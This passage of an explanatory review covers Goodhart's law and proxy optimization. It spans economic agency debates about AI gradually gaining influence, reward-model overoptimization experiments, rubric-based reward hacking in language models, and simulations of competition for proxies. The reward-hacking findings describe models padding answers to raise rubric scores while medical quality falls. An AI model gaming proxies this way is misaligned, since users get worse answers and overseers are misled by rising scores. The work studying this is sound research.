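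Other experiments found that describing an incentive had little effect. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 68.6 percent accuracy when promised pay and 68.1 percent when not. The paper attributes this to models performing a fixed computation and being unable to try harder. That explanation seems less convincing for models that can reason for longer before answering. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reports that two models did not exaggerate their success on 60 short tasks with outside checks. All three experiments put the incentive in the prompt, whereas Wang and Huang mainly consider rewards that shape a system during training.

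### Does agency theory rule out a slow decline?

Hanson draws on this economic literature in his objection to Christiano. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or who can coordinate. Economists haven't found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal, and he thinks anyone who believes AI is different needs to argue for it.

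Christiano replied that these models assume an infinitely clever principal as well as an infinitely clever agent. If the agent is much smarter than the principal, the effect should resemble that of an agent with private information. He also changed Hanson's example of a child monarch so that the child is worse off when a neighboring king gets smarter advisers, because keeping up means deferring more and more to advisers at home. Hanson answered that in some economic models the agent is more rational than the principal, and that these models don't show huge extra losses.

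In the teacher example, a head who knows what a bonus does to untested work can decide not to offer one, so the option of paying bonuses never makes the school worse off. But if the head has never noticed the untested work, they will see only that the bonus raises scores, and will reduce a value of 100 to 0 by offering it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal understands the bonus's effect on untested work, and their model can't show how often real principals overlook it.

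Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He argued that economists usually study agents whom courts and rivals can punish, but history contains many who escaped punishment. The "protector" of the young Edward V of England deposed him and probably had him killed, and the ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. One commenter pointed out that a list of deposed children proves little, since advisers deposed adult rulers too. Armstrong would need to compare how often advisers deposed child and adult rulers to show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely.

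Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the economic research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and concluded that it provides little evidence either way. Despite a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The results of agency models also depend heavily on their assumptions. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which the principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action. Economists rarely write such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions, so the absence of these disasters from the literature isn't evidence that they won't happen.

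Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether the scenario requires unusually large *agency rents*, meaning the extra an agent can earn because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. Christiano said it doesn't, because ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich and influential. People would still be better off in absolute terms unless conflict followed, much as China's rise makes Americans richer if the two countries stay at peace. But people would lose their share of influence over the future, which they also care about.

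This is a weaker claim than the one Hanson attacked, and Carlier and Davidson thought his reading of the original post was reasonable. A model of the weaker claim would have to include influence as one of the attributes in true utility. People lose influence whenever AI systems gain a larger share of it, however fast the economy grows, so whether true utility falls depends on how much people value influence compared with wealth.

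Carlier and Davidson report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel to the stronger reading, in which life gets worse overall even without conflict. Since the industrial revolution, people seem to have used more proxies and optimized them harder, yet life has kept getting better.

Hanson objected to the review in the comments, writing that anyone can call a theory's models brittle or limited, and that people who think economists have neglected the principal's ignorance should build models of it and show that they are useful. Wang and Huang do not model this ignorance, because nobody in their model chooses the evaluation.

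## Proxy and true reward in trained systems

Besides modeling optimizers, researchers have optimized real systems against proxies and recorded the effect on a second measure that stands in for true utility. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, so the two measures are called *proxy reward* and *true reward*. True reward sometimes rises and then falls, and in a few recent experiments it ended below its starting level. Whether true reward falls depends mostly on the kind of errors in the proxy.

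### Small worlds with a known true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used simulated worlds small enough for them to calculate the effect of a proxy directly. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff the agent could slip off. Others were trees of branching choices, or sets of up to 512 states with random connections.

In each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random and named one the true reward. They made proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The agent then pursued each proxy at increasing levels of optimization pressure, from acting at random to always choosing the best action for the proxy.

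True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments, counting any drop from the peak, however small. This figure depends on the mix of worlds and proxies that the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

Karwowski and colleagues measured the distance between proxy and true reward as an angle. A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, so it defines a direction. They removed the parts of each list that can't affect which behavior is better, then took the angle between the resulting directions. At 0 degrees, both rewards rank every behavior in the same order, and at 90 degrees they are unrelated.

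They also explain the falls in true reward geometrically. They represent a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a shape with flat faces. The optimizer moves through the shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and true reward rises too if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises true reward fastest. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower true reward.

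Suppose a robot has 6 hours of battery life a day to spend tidying or watering plants. The true reward is the hours of tidying plus twice the hours of watering. The proxy reverses the weights, counting each hour of tidying twice and each hour of watering once.

| Tidying hours | Watering hours | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
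| 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The robot does more of both chores until the battery limits it, then trades watering for more tidying. True reward peaks at 8 and ends at 6, far above its starting value of 0. Karwowski and colleagues would count this as a fall, although the robot's owner is better off than at the start.

### Stopping early without seeing the true reward

Neth's "chill optimization" requires people to notice when true utility starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that instead requires only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved drops below sin(θ) times the fastest gain possible in any direction.

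In the robot example, the angle is about 37 degrees, and its sine is 0.6. The proxy first rises by 2.24 per unit of distance, so the rule stops the robot when the rate falls below 0.6 times that, or 1.34. The rate along the battery limit is 0.71, so the robot stops at 4 hours of tidying and 2 of watering, where true reward is highest.

The rule is cautious because it allows for every true reward within the angle. Suppose the owner cared only about tidying, which is about 27 degrees from the proxy. The robot would still stop at 4 hours, even though continuing would have given the owner 6.

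In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the world. The guarantee also fails if people think the proxy is more accurate than it is.

### The first curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurement on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Reward models for language models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Collecting enough human judgments to track true reward would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

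They optimized against each proxy using *best-of-n* sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

To measure the amount of optimization, they used *KL divergence*, which is a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score well:

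- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α describes the early benefit of optimizing, and β describes how quickly that benefit shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for instance, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and is still 1.16 when n is 60,000. The formula returns to zero when n is roughly 200 billion, so best-of-n would do net harm in this case only beyond that point. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, because each step of training builds on the last.

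With larger proxy models, true reward reached a higher peak and then declined more slowly. More training data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The size of the language model doing the optimizing mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its true reward peaked after almost the same amount of optimization. This fits Hanson's doubt that more capable agents do more damage, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

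### When the largest scores are mostly error

In the models that Maier and colleagues discuss, a proxy score is the true value plus a random error. If the two are independent and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true value of 3, because value and error vary equally and each accounts for half the score on average. Doubling the score doubles the expected value, so optimization always helps. Gao and colleagues point out that this model can't explain their results, because their gold scores fell.

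*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends heavily on the *tail* of its error, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. The table compares a standard normal error with a heavy-tailed one (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom), with the true value normally distributed in both cases.

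| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

The expected true value declines at high scores because the error has heavy tails, not because it has a larger spread. If the error were normal with the same spread, the expected true value would be 1.5 at a score of 6 and would keep rising with the score. With heavy tails, a score of 20 almost always comes from a huge error, so it is very weak evidence of the true value.

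As the score grows, the expected true value returns to 0, the average for an answer chosen at random. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the optimization eventually becomes useless rather than harmful.

Their main result is that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose the chance that the reward overrates an answer by more than t is 1 in t². A model could learn to give answers overrated by more than 1,000 once in a hundred times instead of once in a million. This would raise its average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Giving answers overrated by more than 10,000 once in a thousand times would raise the average as much, at a KL divergence of 0.01. The model would behave normally almost all the time, and its higher score would come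 from a few vastly overrated answers. Such policies provably exist, but training might not find them.

Other limits may work better. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL Penalty*, an earlier post on the same research, proposes capping how much more likely any action can become, as quantilizers do. An update to *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic*, another post in the series, mentions a 2025 proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence limits the gap between proxy and true reward if the two are correlated to begin with.

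True reward can end up *below* its starting level only if the error is related to the true value. Competition for resources can cause this, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that it can also happen when the proxy is less reliable for bad answers than for good ones, even with normally distributed errors. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and bad ones 0, both are equally common, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. Among answers with proxy scores above 6, bad ones then outnumber good ones by about 4,700 to 1.

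### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored thousands of random strings and thousands of strings written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling greatly overrated, but found only small gains. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also notes that scores from widely used open-source reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, and its experiments had to use artificially created heavy tails.

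This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because it covers only the scores and the theorems concern the errors. Gui and colleagues compared scores with correctness, using data published in 2024 on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation.

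With one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at best-of-2 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at best-of-32. Three others lowered correctness as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from, and by best-of-32 they had lowered it by 8 to 17 points. The spread of scores in the tail did not help predict which combinations would fail. A reward model's accuracy at ranking answers and the share of correct answers among those it scored highest both predicted failure very well.

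But best-of-32 is mild optimization. If a reward model is badly wrong about only the 0.1 percent of answers it scores highest, best-of-32 has a 3 percent chance of picking one of them, while best-of-10,000 will almost certainly pick one. Cross and colleagues' thin spike is an extreme version of this problem.

### Measurements from 2026

Developers now also train language models on *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good answer. Another language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. Such a reward has a maximum, so it can't have the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues worry about. True reward can still fall, apparently because the rubrics leave out some of what makes an answer good.

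The largest drop is in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of open-weight models in the Qwen3 family. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its score on the kind of criteria used in training from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

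The trained model wrote answers about four times as long as before. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the crucial decision by adding plenty of easy advice. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met all of them, recovered about a third of the loss. This penalizes missing any criterion in a group, much as multiplying the two attributes in the school example penalizes neglecting either one. Limiting answer length recovered almost nothing, and a KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to nearly stop the learning.

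The effect varied by subject. On a similar measure, quality fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The study doesn't establish why writing improved.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished errors in checking answers against a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5 models using either a weak or a strong checker and judged the results with three leading models from different companies. With the weak checker, the share of newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected grew, rising from 39 to 65 percent in medicine. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong checker it was still improving at the end of training.

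But better checking didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. The three judges preferred the strongly checked medical model to the untrained one on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, while factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding. This is close to what the theorems on subset proxies predict, although Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and haven't shown that the imbalance caused the declines.

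*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found smaller declines in Qwen3 models trained to write stories that other Qwen3 models judged. A larger gold judge rated the stories on the Elo scale used in chess. Between their peak and the end of training, models lost an average of 60 points when the training judge gave only a verdict, and 130 when it reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would therefore prefer the peak version to the final one about 59 and 68 percent of the time, respectively. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, so higher accuracy on an ordinary test didn't make a judge safer to optimize against.

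These results also complicate the earlier finding about model size. Under the judges that reasoned, a writer with 8 billion parameters reached a higher peak than smaller writers but began to decline around step 130, compared with step 320 for one with 4 billion. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, around step 460. Under judges that gave only a verdict, larger writers did better. More capable agents can therefore stop benefiting from optimizing a flawed proxy sooner, but they don't always.

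Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to find out how much extra data helps. They prove that, in a simplified model, the possible gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much true reward varies between answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, this ceiling stops rising, and more optimization can't raise it.

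In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew roughly in line with √log M, as the formula suggests, though log M fit almost as well. Either way, the returns from more data are small. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. More data delays overoptimization, but each further improvement requires far more data than the last. The formula gives a limit on the best result available but doesn't predict how far true reward falls after the peak.

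### What stands in for true reward

Every "true" reward in these experiments is itself a measure that researchers chose. Gao and colleagues say their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want. If the gold model doesn't measure something people want, its score can keep rising while that thing gets worse.

In the story-writing experiment, for example, Raychev and colleagues looked at one set of stories from the point in training where the gold judge rated them highest, and 94 percent had the same opening line. Variety across stories had collapsed, which a reader of a single story wouldn't notice, and the gold judge saw only two stories at a time. This judge had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with 79 percent of them on stories written by people. Nobody has checked whether it agrees with people about the trained models' stories. A different AI judge that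 compared the two kinds of training preferred the gold judge's favorite in only 42 of 80 cases.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends gold judges by arguing that a judge that is too generous by a constant amount shifts its whole curve up, but can't make the curve fall while the proxy's rises. This is correct for a constant bias, but training changes the answers, and a judge might be fair to ordinary answers and unfair to the strange ones that appear later. Tests of whether code works or a sum is correct largely avoid this problem, but they apply to only a small part of what people value.

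The experiments also don't test how a society would respond. Each has one system and one proxy, and researchers who see the gold score fall can easily go back to an earlier version of the model. They have no rivals who would gain an advantage by carrying on, and nobody loses the skills needed to do the work without the system.

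## Simulated competition for a proxy

Scientists, schools and companies often can't stop pursuing a flawed proxy, because anyone who ignores it may lose their place to someone who doesn't. Two agent-based models simulate this competition. In the first, standards collapse even though nobody tries to raise the proxy. In the second, people also want to do good work, and the decline stops partway.

### Laboratories that compete to publish

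In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that compete on how much they publish. Publications are the proxy for the goal of reliable knowledge. The laboratories never cheat or change their methods to get ahead.

Each laboratory has an effort level e between 1 and 100, which represents how careful its methods are. Careful work is slow, so the chance of starting a new study in any time step is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). One in ten new hypotheses is true. A laboratory recognizes a true hypothesis 80 percent of the time and mistakes a false one for true with probability 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.2e). Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

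These formulas give the average output of a laboratory over 100 time steps, which is roughly its lifetime:

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

After each time step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest, then picks ten again and copies the one that has earned the most credit. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort level, with a 1 percent chance of a small random change. Laboratories that put in less effort publish more, so they are copied more often, and average effort falls to very low levels. When Smaldino and McElreath held effort fixed and let the power to detect true hypotheses evolve instead, the laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true.

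The careless laboratories also publish more true findings, because they run more studies. Science is worse off only if readers can't easily tell the 8 true findings from the 60 false ones. That is a reasonable assumption, but the model doesn't include readers, so it measures the decline in reliability but not whether anyone is worse off overall.

In the multitask models, a worker shifts effort because a bonus makes it worthwhile. Here, the outcome would be the same even if no laboratory cared about its publication count. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives a biological example. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must race to reach one. One observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed is a proxy for health, but a weak infant with strong forearms can beat a healthier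 one, and marsupials are now born with exceptionally strong forearms.

Unlike the theorems on unmeasured attributes, the simulation produces a path over time, but it doesn't show how long the changes would take in real laboratories. Smaldino and McElreath ran it for a million time steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, which would be 300,000 years if a real laboratory lasted 30. They describe their runs as illustrative, and the speed of change depends on how often and how much inherited methods vary.

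### Checking each other's results

Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat published studies. If a finding failed to replicate, the laboratory that published it lost 100 times the credit it had gained from publishing. When half of all studies were replications, effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

The penalty fails because the program copies the most successful laboratories, not the average ones. Suppose the ten candidates for copying are five careful laboratories and five careless ones, and each careless one has a 50 percent chance of losing 100 points. The careless laboratories do far worse on average, but there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of them avoids the loss, and that laboratory will probably have the most credit of all ten.

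In another version, laboratories also inherited how often they replicated other people's work, starting at 1 percent of studies. Smaldino and McElreath reported that this rate rose slowly to about 8 percent, but the result came from a coding error that made every laboratory replicate 1 percent of the time, whatever rate it had inherited. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes a new program, written from the published description without looking at the original code, that matched the other simulation results but not this one. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction.

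In the corrected model, replication rises to nearly 100 percent of studies after about 730,000 steps and then falls again. At the starting level of effort, a new study has only a 12.5 percent chance of a publishable result, so it earns 0.125 points on average (ignoring what happens if others check it), while a replication always earns 0.5. Laboratories therefore switch to replication, and they do it quickly and carelessly because a careless replication earns as much as a careful one. Once effort is so low that most new studies produce a positive result, new studies earn more than replications and laboratories return to them. The original conclusion stands because effort still collapses, although it takes more than the original million steps to fall as far. But early in the run, effort falls because quick replications earn points, so the rise in replication contributes to the decline.

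Publishing negative results would remove more of the pressure. If journals accepted every result and all of them counted equally, the least careful laboratory would publish 1.6 times as much as one at the starting level, instead of 8.7 times. The remaining advantage exists because careless work is faster. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) examines how common or prestigious negative results would have to be. According to Kohrt and colleagues, this follow-up chose parents in proportion to their credit, instead of taking the best of ten, and found qualitatively similar results.

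### Sixty years of small samples

Smaldino and McElreath compared their argument with real science by gathering 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and it is low when samples are small. The average power to detect small effects was only 24 percent and showed no upward trend, although a widely cited 1962 paper had called for improvement.

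Selection for publications would explain why such appeals had no effect. But the simulation predicts that methods get worse, and these data show no change. Large samples are also expensive, and many researchers misunderstand statistics, so statistical power might have stayed low even without selection. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive. They also acknowledge that they didn't test the model's sensitivity to all its settings, and that many hiring committees try to judge the quality of a scientist's work.

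### Adding a wish to do good work

The laboratories in this model have no way to respond to the goal. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, added one. The model usually has 100 competitors, who might be scientists, doctors or firms. Each has a *practice*, meaning an inherited way of working, which the model represents as a direction. A practice at 0 degrees serves only the proxy. The goal lies in another direction, γ degrees away. A competitor who works with effort e in direction θ produces:

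- proxy score = e × cos θ
- goal value = e × cos(γ − θ)

Goal value corresponds to true utility, and cos γ measures how much information the proxy carries about the goal, with 1 for a perfect proxy. In Braganza's main case, γ is 45 degrees, so cos γ is about 0.71. This amounts to a goal that weights measured and unmeasured work equally and a proxy that counts only measured work. Someone who works purely for the proxy then produces about 71 percent as much goal value as someone who puts the same effort purely into the goal. At 90 degrees, pure proxy work adds no goal value, and beyond 90 degrees it reduces it.

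One round of the contest goes as follows:

1. Competitors take turns, in random order, to compare their proxy scores with a survival threshold. The level of competition, c, is the share of competitors below the threshold. At c = 0.9, only the top tenth are safe.
2. At each turn, the competitor considers several changes in effort, from −10 to +10, and picks the one with the highest utility. Utility is the satisfaction of serving the goal, plus the gain or loss from the contest, minus the cost of effort.
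3. The program ranks everyone again. Each competitor below the threshold then risks losing their place for good, usually with a 10 percent chance.
4. A newcomer fills each empty place and copies the practice of a randomly chosen competitor above the threshold, with a random error of about 2 degrees. Newcomers don't inherit talent.

The satisfaction term is g × goal value, where g is the strength of the intrinsic motive. The contest term is the distance above the threshold raised to the power 0.88, and a shortfall counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Both numbers come from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. The penalty for effort e is e² divided by talent, which averages 10.

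For example, suppose γ is 45 degrees, g is 1 and the threshold is 8. A competitor with a talent of 10 and a practice of 22.5 degrees, halfway between proxy and goal, works at effort 8. The proxy score is 7.4, just below the threshold, and utility is about −0.5. Raising effort to 9 brings the score to 8.3 and utility to about 0.6, which is higher than any other change on the list would give. When others do the same, the threshold rises and everyone has to work harder to keep meeting it.

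### Where the drift stops

A competitor with a purely proxy-oriented practice needs an effort of 8 to reach a score of 8. One with a purely goal-oriented practice needs an effort of 11.3, and the cost of that effort is exactly twice as high. Therefore, if nobody cares about the goal (g = 0), selection pushes practices towards the proxy, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

With g at 1 and γ at 45 degrees, Braganza found that the average practice moved towards the proxy but stopped before reaching it. Over 10,000 rounds, it settled at a similar angle at every level of competition, and it settled faster when competition was stronger. A 2019 draft, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, had already described such a stable level.

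The drift stops because people who work only for the proxy get less satisfaction from their work, put in less effort and lose to others. In a simplified version of the model, each point of proxy score is always worth as much to a competitor as each point of goal value. The best effort for a competitor with a talent of 10 is then 5 × (cos θ + cos(45° − θ)).

| Practice (θ) | Effort | Proxy score | Goal value |
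|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (pure proxy) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 33.75° | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 45° (pure goal) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

Selection favors the highest proxy score, so practices settle at 11.25 degrees. More generally, they settle at the angle where

tan 2θ = g sin γ ÷ (1 + g cos γ)

This angle is 0 when g is 0. It grows as the motive gets stronger but never passes half of γ, so selection keeps practices closer to the proxy than to the goal, however much people care about the goal.

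The information in the proxy matters even more. With the same motive, the goal value at the stable point is 10 for a perfect proxy, 7.5 when γ is 45 degrees, 2.5 when it is 90 degrees and about −0.6 when it is 135 degrees. In the last case, the contest does slight harm even though every competitor cares about the goal.

In Braganza's fuller simulations, as in the simplified version, γ and g mainly determine the stable level, while the other settings mostly affect how fast practices reach it or how much they vary. This held in more than 100 additional runs, and a stable level still appeared under a different selection rule. In one variant, competitors could choose their practices as well as their effort, and the stable angle roughly doubled. The same change exactly doubles the angle in the simplified version, because competitors choose the practice they find most satisfying, at 22.5 degrees,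 instead of inheriting the one that scores highest.

In the model, only the intrinsic motive stops the drift. Braganza warns that AI systems may lack this motive, in which case using them to compete would let the drift continue. The claim that they may lack it is an assumption, not a result of the simulation. In Malenfant's text game, some language models did give up part of their own payoff to protect a partner.

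### When competition serves the goal

Competition for a proxy is often beneficial in this model because it makes competitors work harder and tends to keep the talented ones. In runs of 100 rounds with γ at 45 degrees and no intrinsic motive, average goal value was highest when about 60 percent of competitors were below the threshold. With less competition, they had less reason to try. At 90 percent, many found the threshold out of reach and gave up.

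People with goal-oriented practices were among the first to give up, even when they were talented. Some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners did. Average utility at this level of competition was also negative, because most people were failing and working hard to avoid failure.

The best level of competition is lower in the long run. With an intrinsic motive of 1, it fell to about 20 percent after 10,000 rounds. It is also much lower when the proxy is poor. With γ at 90 degrees and no intrinsic motive, the proxy score peaked at a competition level of about 60 percent, so a government that judged the system by its proxy would choose far too much competition. When γ is above 90 degrees, a stronger wish to serve the goal can lower proxy scores, so the same government might try to discourage that wish.

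Hanson's expectation of modest losses fits a system with an informative proxy and moderate competition, while Christiano's worry fits one with a wide angle γ. Braganza suspects that γ is often closer to 90 degrees than to 0 in complex social systems, because they offer more ways to game a measure, but doesn't estimate it for any real institution. The angle also stays fixed during each run, whereas a model of Christiano's scenario would probably have to let it widen as competitors discover new ways to raise the proxy.

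Braganza didn't calibrate the model, but compared it with experiments in which people compete for prizes. The simulation reproduces several of their findings, such as people splitting into those who try hard and those who give up. These findings concern how hard people work, so they don't test whether practices drift away from a goal. Reproducing them also depends on the shape of the contest term, which Braganza took from earlier psychological research.

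A more relevant test starts from a known flaw in a proxy, which is that journals prefer positive results. Braganza had shown in an earlier model that this preference should split studies into two groups, one with high statistical power and one with low. Researchers have found that pattern in published work. The test is useful because the model predicts a particular kind of damage, although the pattern could have other explanations.

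### Why nobody stops alone

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory that raised its effort from 1 to 75 while the others stayed at 1 would cut its output from 68 papers to 8. It would have almost no descendants, and the literature would hardly improve. Competition for real scientific jobs has intensified. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research agency, averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

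John, Braganza and colleagues describe how Princeton tried to halt the steady rise in its students' grades, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy. In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails, and some of them began breeding rats. Unlike Princeton, the government could end its failed scheme because no rival would profit if it stopped paying.

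Both simulations partly assume the trap they illustrate, because laboratories can't agree on common standards and Braganza's competitors can't vote to change the proxy, even though all of them may know that it serves the goal badly. Real institutions sometimes change the rules. For example, a growing number of journals accept *registered reports*, in which they approve a study's plan before anyone knows the results. Papers published this way report negative results much more often than the rest of the literature. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance therefore applies here too, though a modeller could answer it by letting people change the rules and testing how difficult this must be to keep them trapped.

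John and colleagues argue only that there is a *pressure* towards failure when a proxy has consequences for those it measures and there are many ways to raise it without serving the goal. They expect more complex systems to be more vulnerable, but say that nobody has rigorously tested this. Other forces may counteract the pressure. A firm that rewards its sales staff for useless phone calls will lose money, and its managers will change the measure or the firm will fail. But this process protects profit, which is also a proxy, so it helps customers only as far as profit reflects what is good for them. Braganza argues that a whole market or academic system usually has no such check, because nothing selects between entire systems.

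One commentary published alongside the article questioned how general the pressure is, because mental shortcuts also rely on proxies but feedback doesn't make them fail. This may be because the part that sets the goal and the part that pursues it are aligned, which fits Braganza's finding that a shared goal limits the damage. Another commentary argued that proxy failure in academia is already more advanced than the article describes, with different groups making each other's proxies worse. A third pointed out that institutions often adopted metrics because people thought personal judgment was unfair. A university that stopped counting publications might go back to hiring its professors' friends, a possibility that neither simulation includes.

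## A model of delegation and lost skill

In the competition models, people could always return to better methods if the pressure eased. They may lose that option once they hand the work to a machine, because skills fade without practice. Park, Kim and Han (2026) model this process with two equations in *The enrichment paradox*. They conclude that human ability collapses abruptly once AI is about 85 percent as capable as a human expert.

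The model contains no proxy, but it is relevant to the claim that delegation removes the ability to correct course, since people who have lost a skill are less able to check the system that replaced it.

### Two equations

Human capability, H, ranges from 0 (no skill) to 1 (full competence). Delegation, D, is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The AI's own capability, K, stays fixed during each run.

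dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, a share of 1 − D. They learn faster the more they already know, as someone who knows algebra picks up calculus more easily, but they slow down as they approach mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets a person with no skill start learning. The second term represents forgetting. People who delegate nothing don't forget, while those who delegate everything lose a fraction β of their remaining capability per unit of time.

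dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than the person and tends to shrink when it is less capable. γ sets how strongly people respond to this difference in capability. D̄ is the average delegation across the population, and δ is the strength of the social pressure to do as others do. This pressure can only raise delegation, so the model does not represent people who are put off AI by seeing others rely on it.

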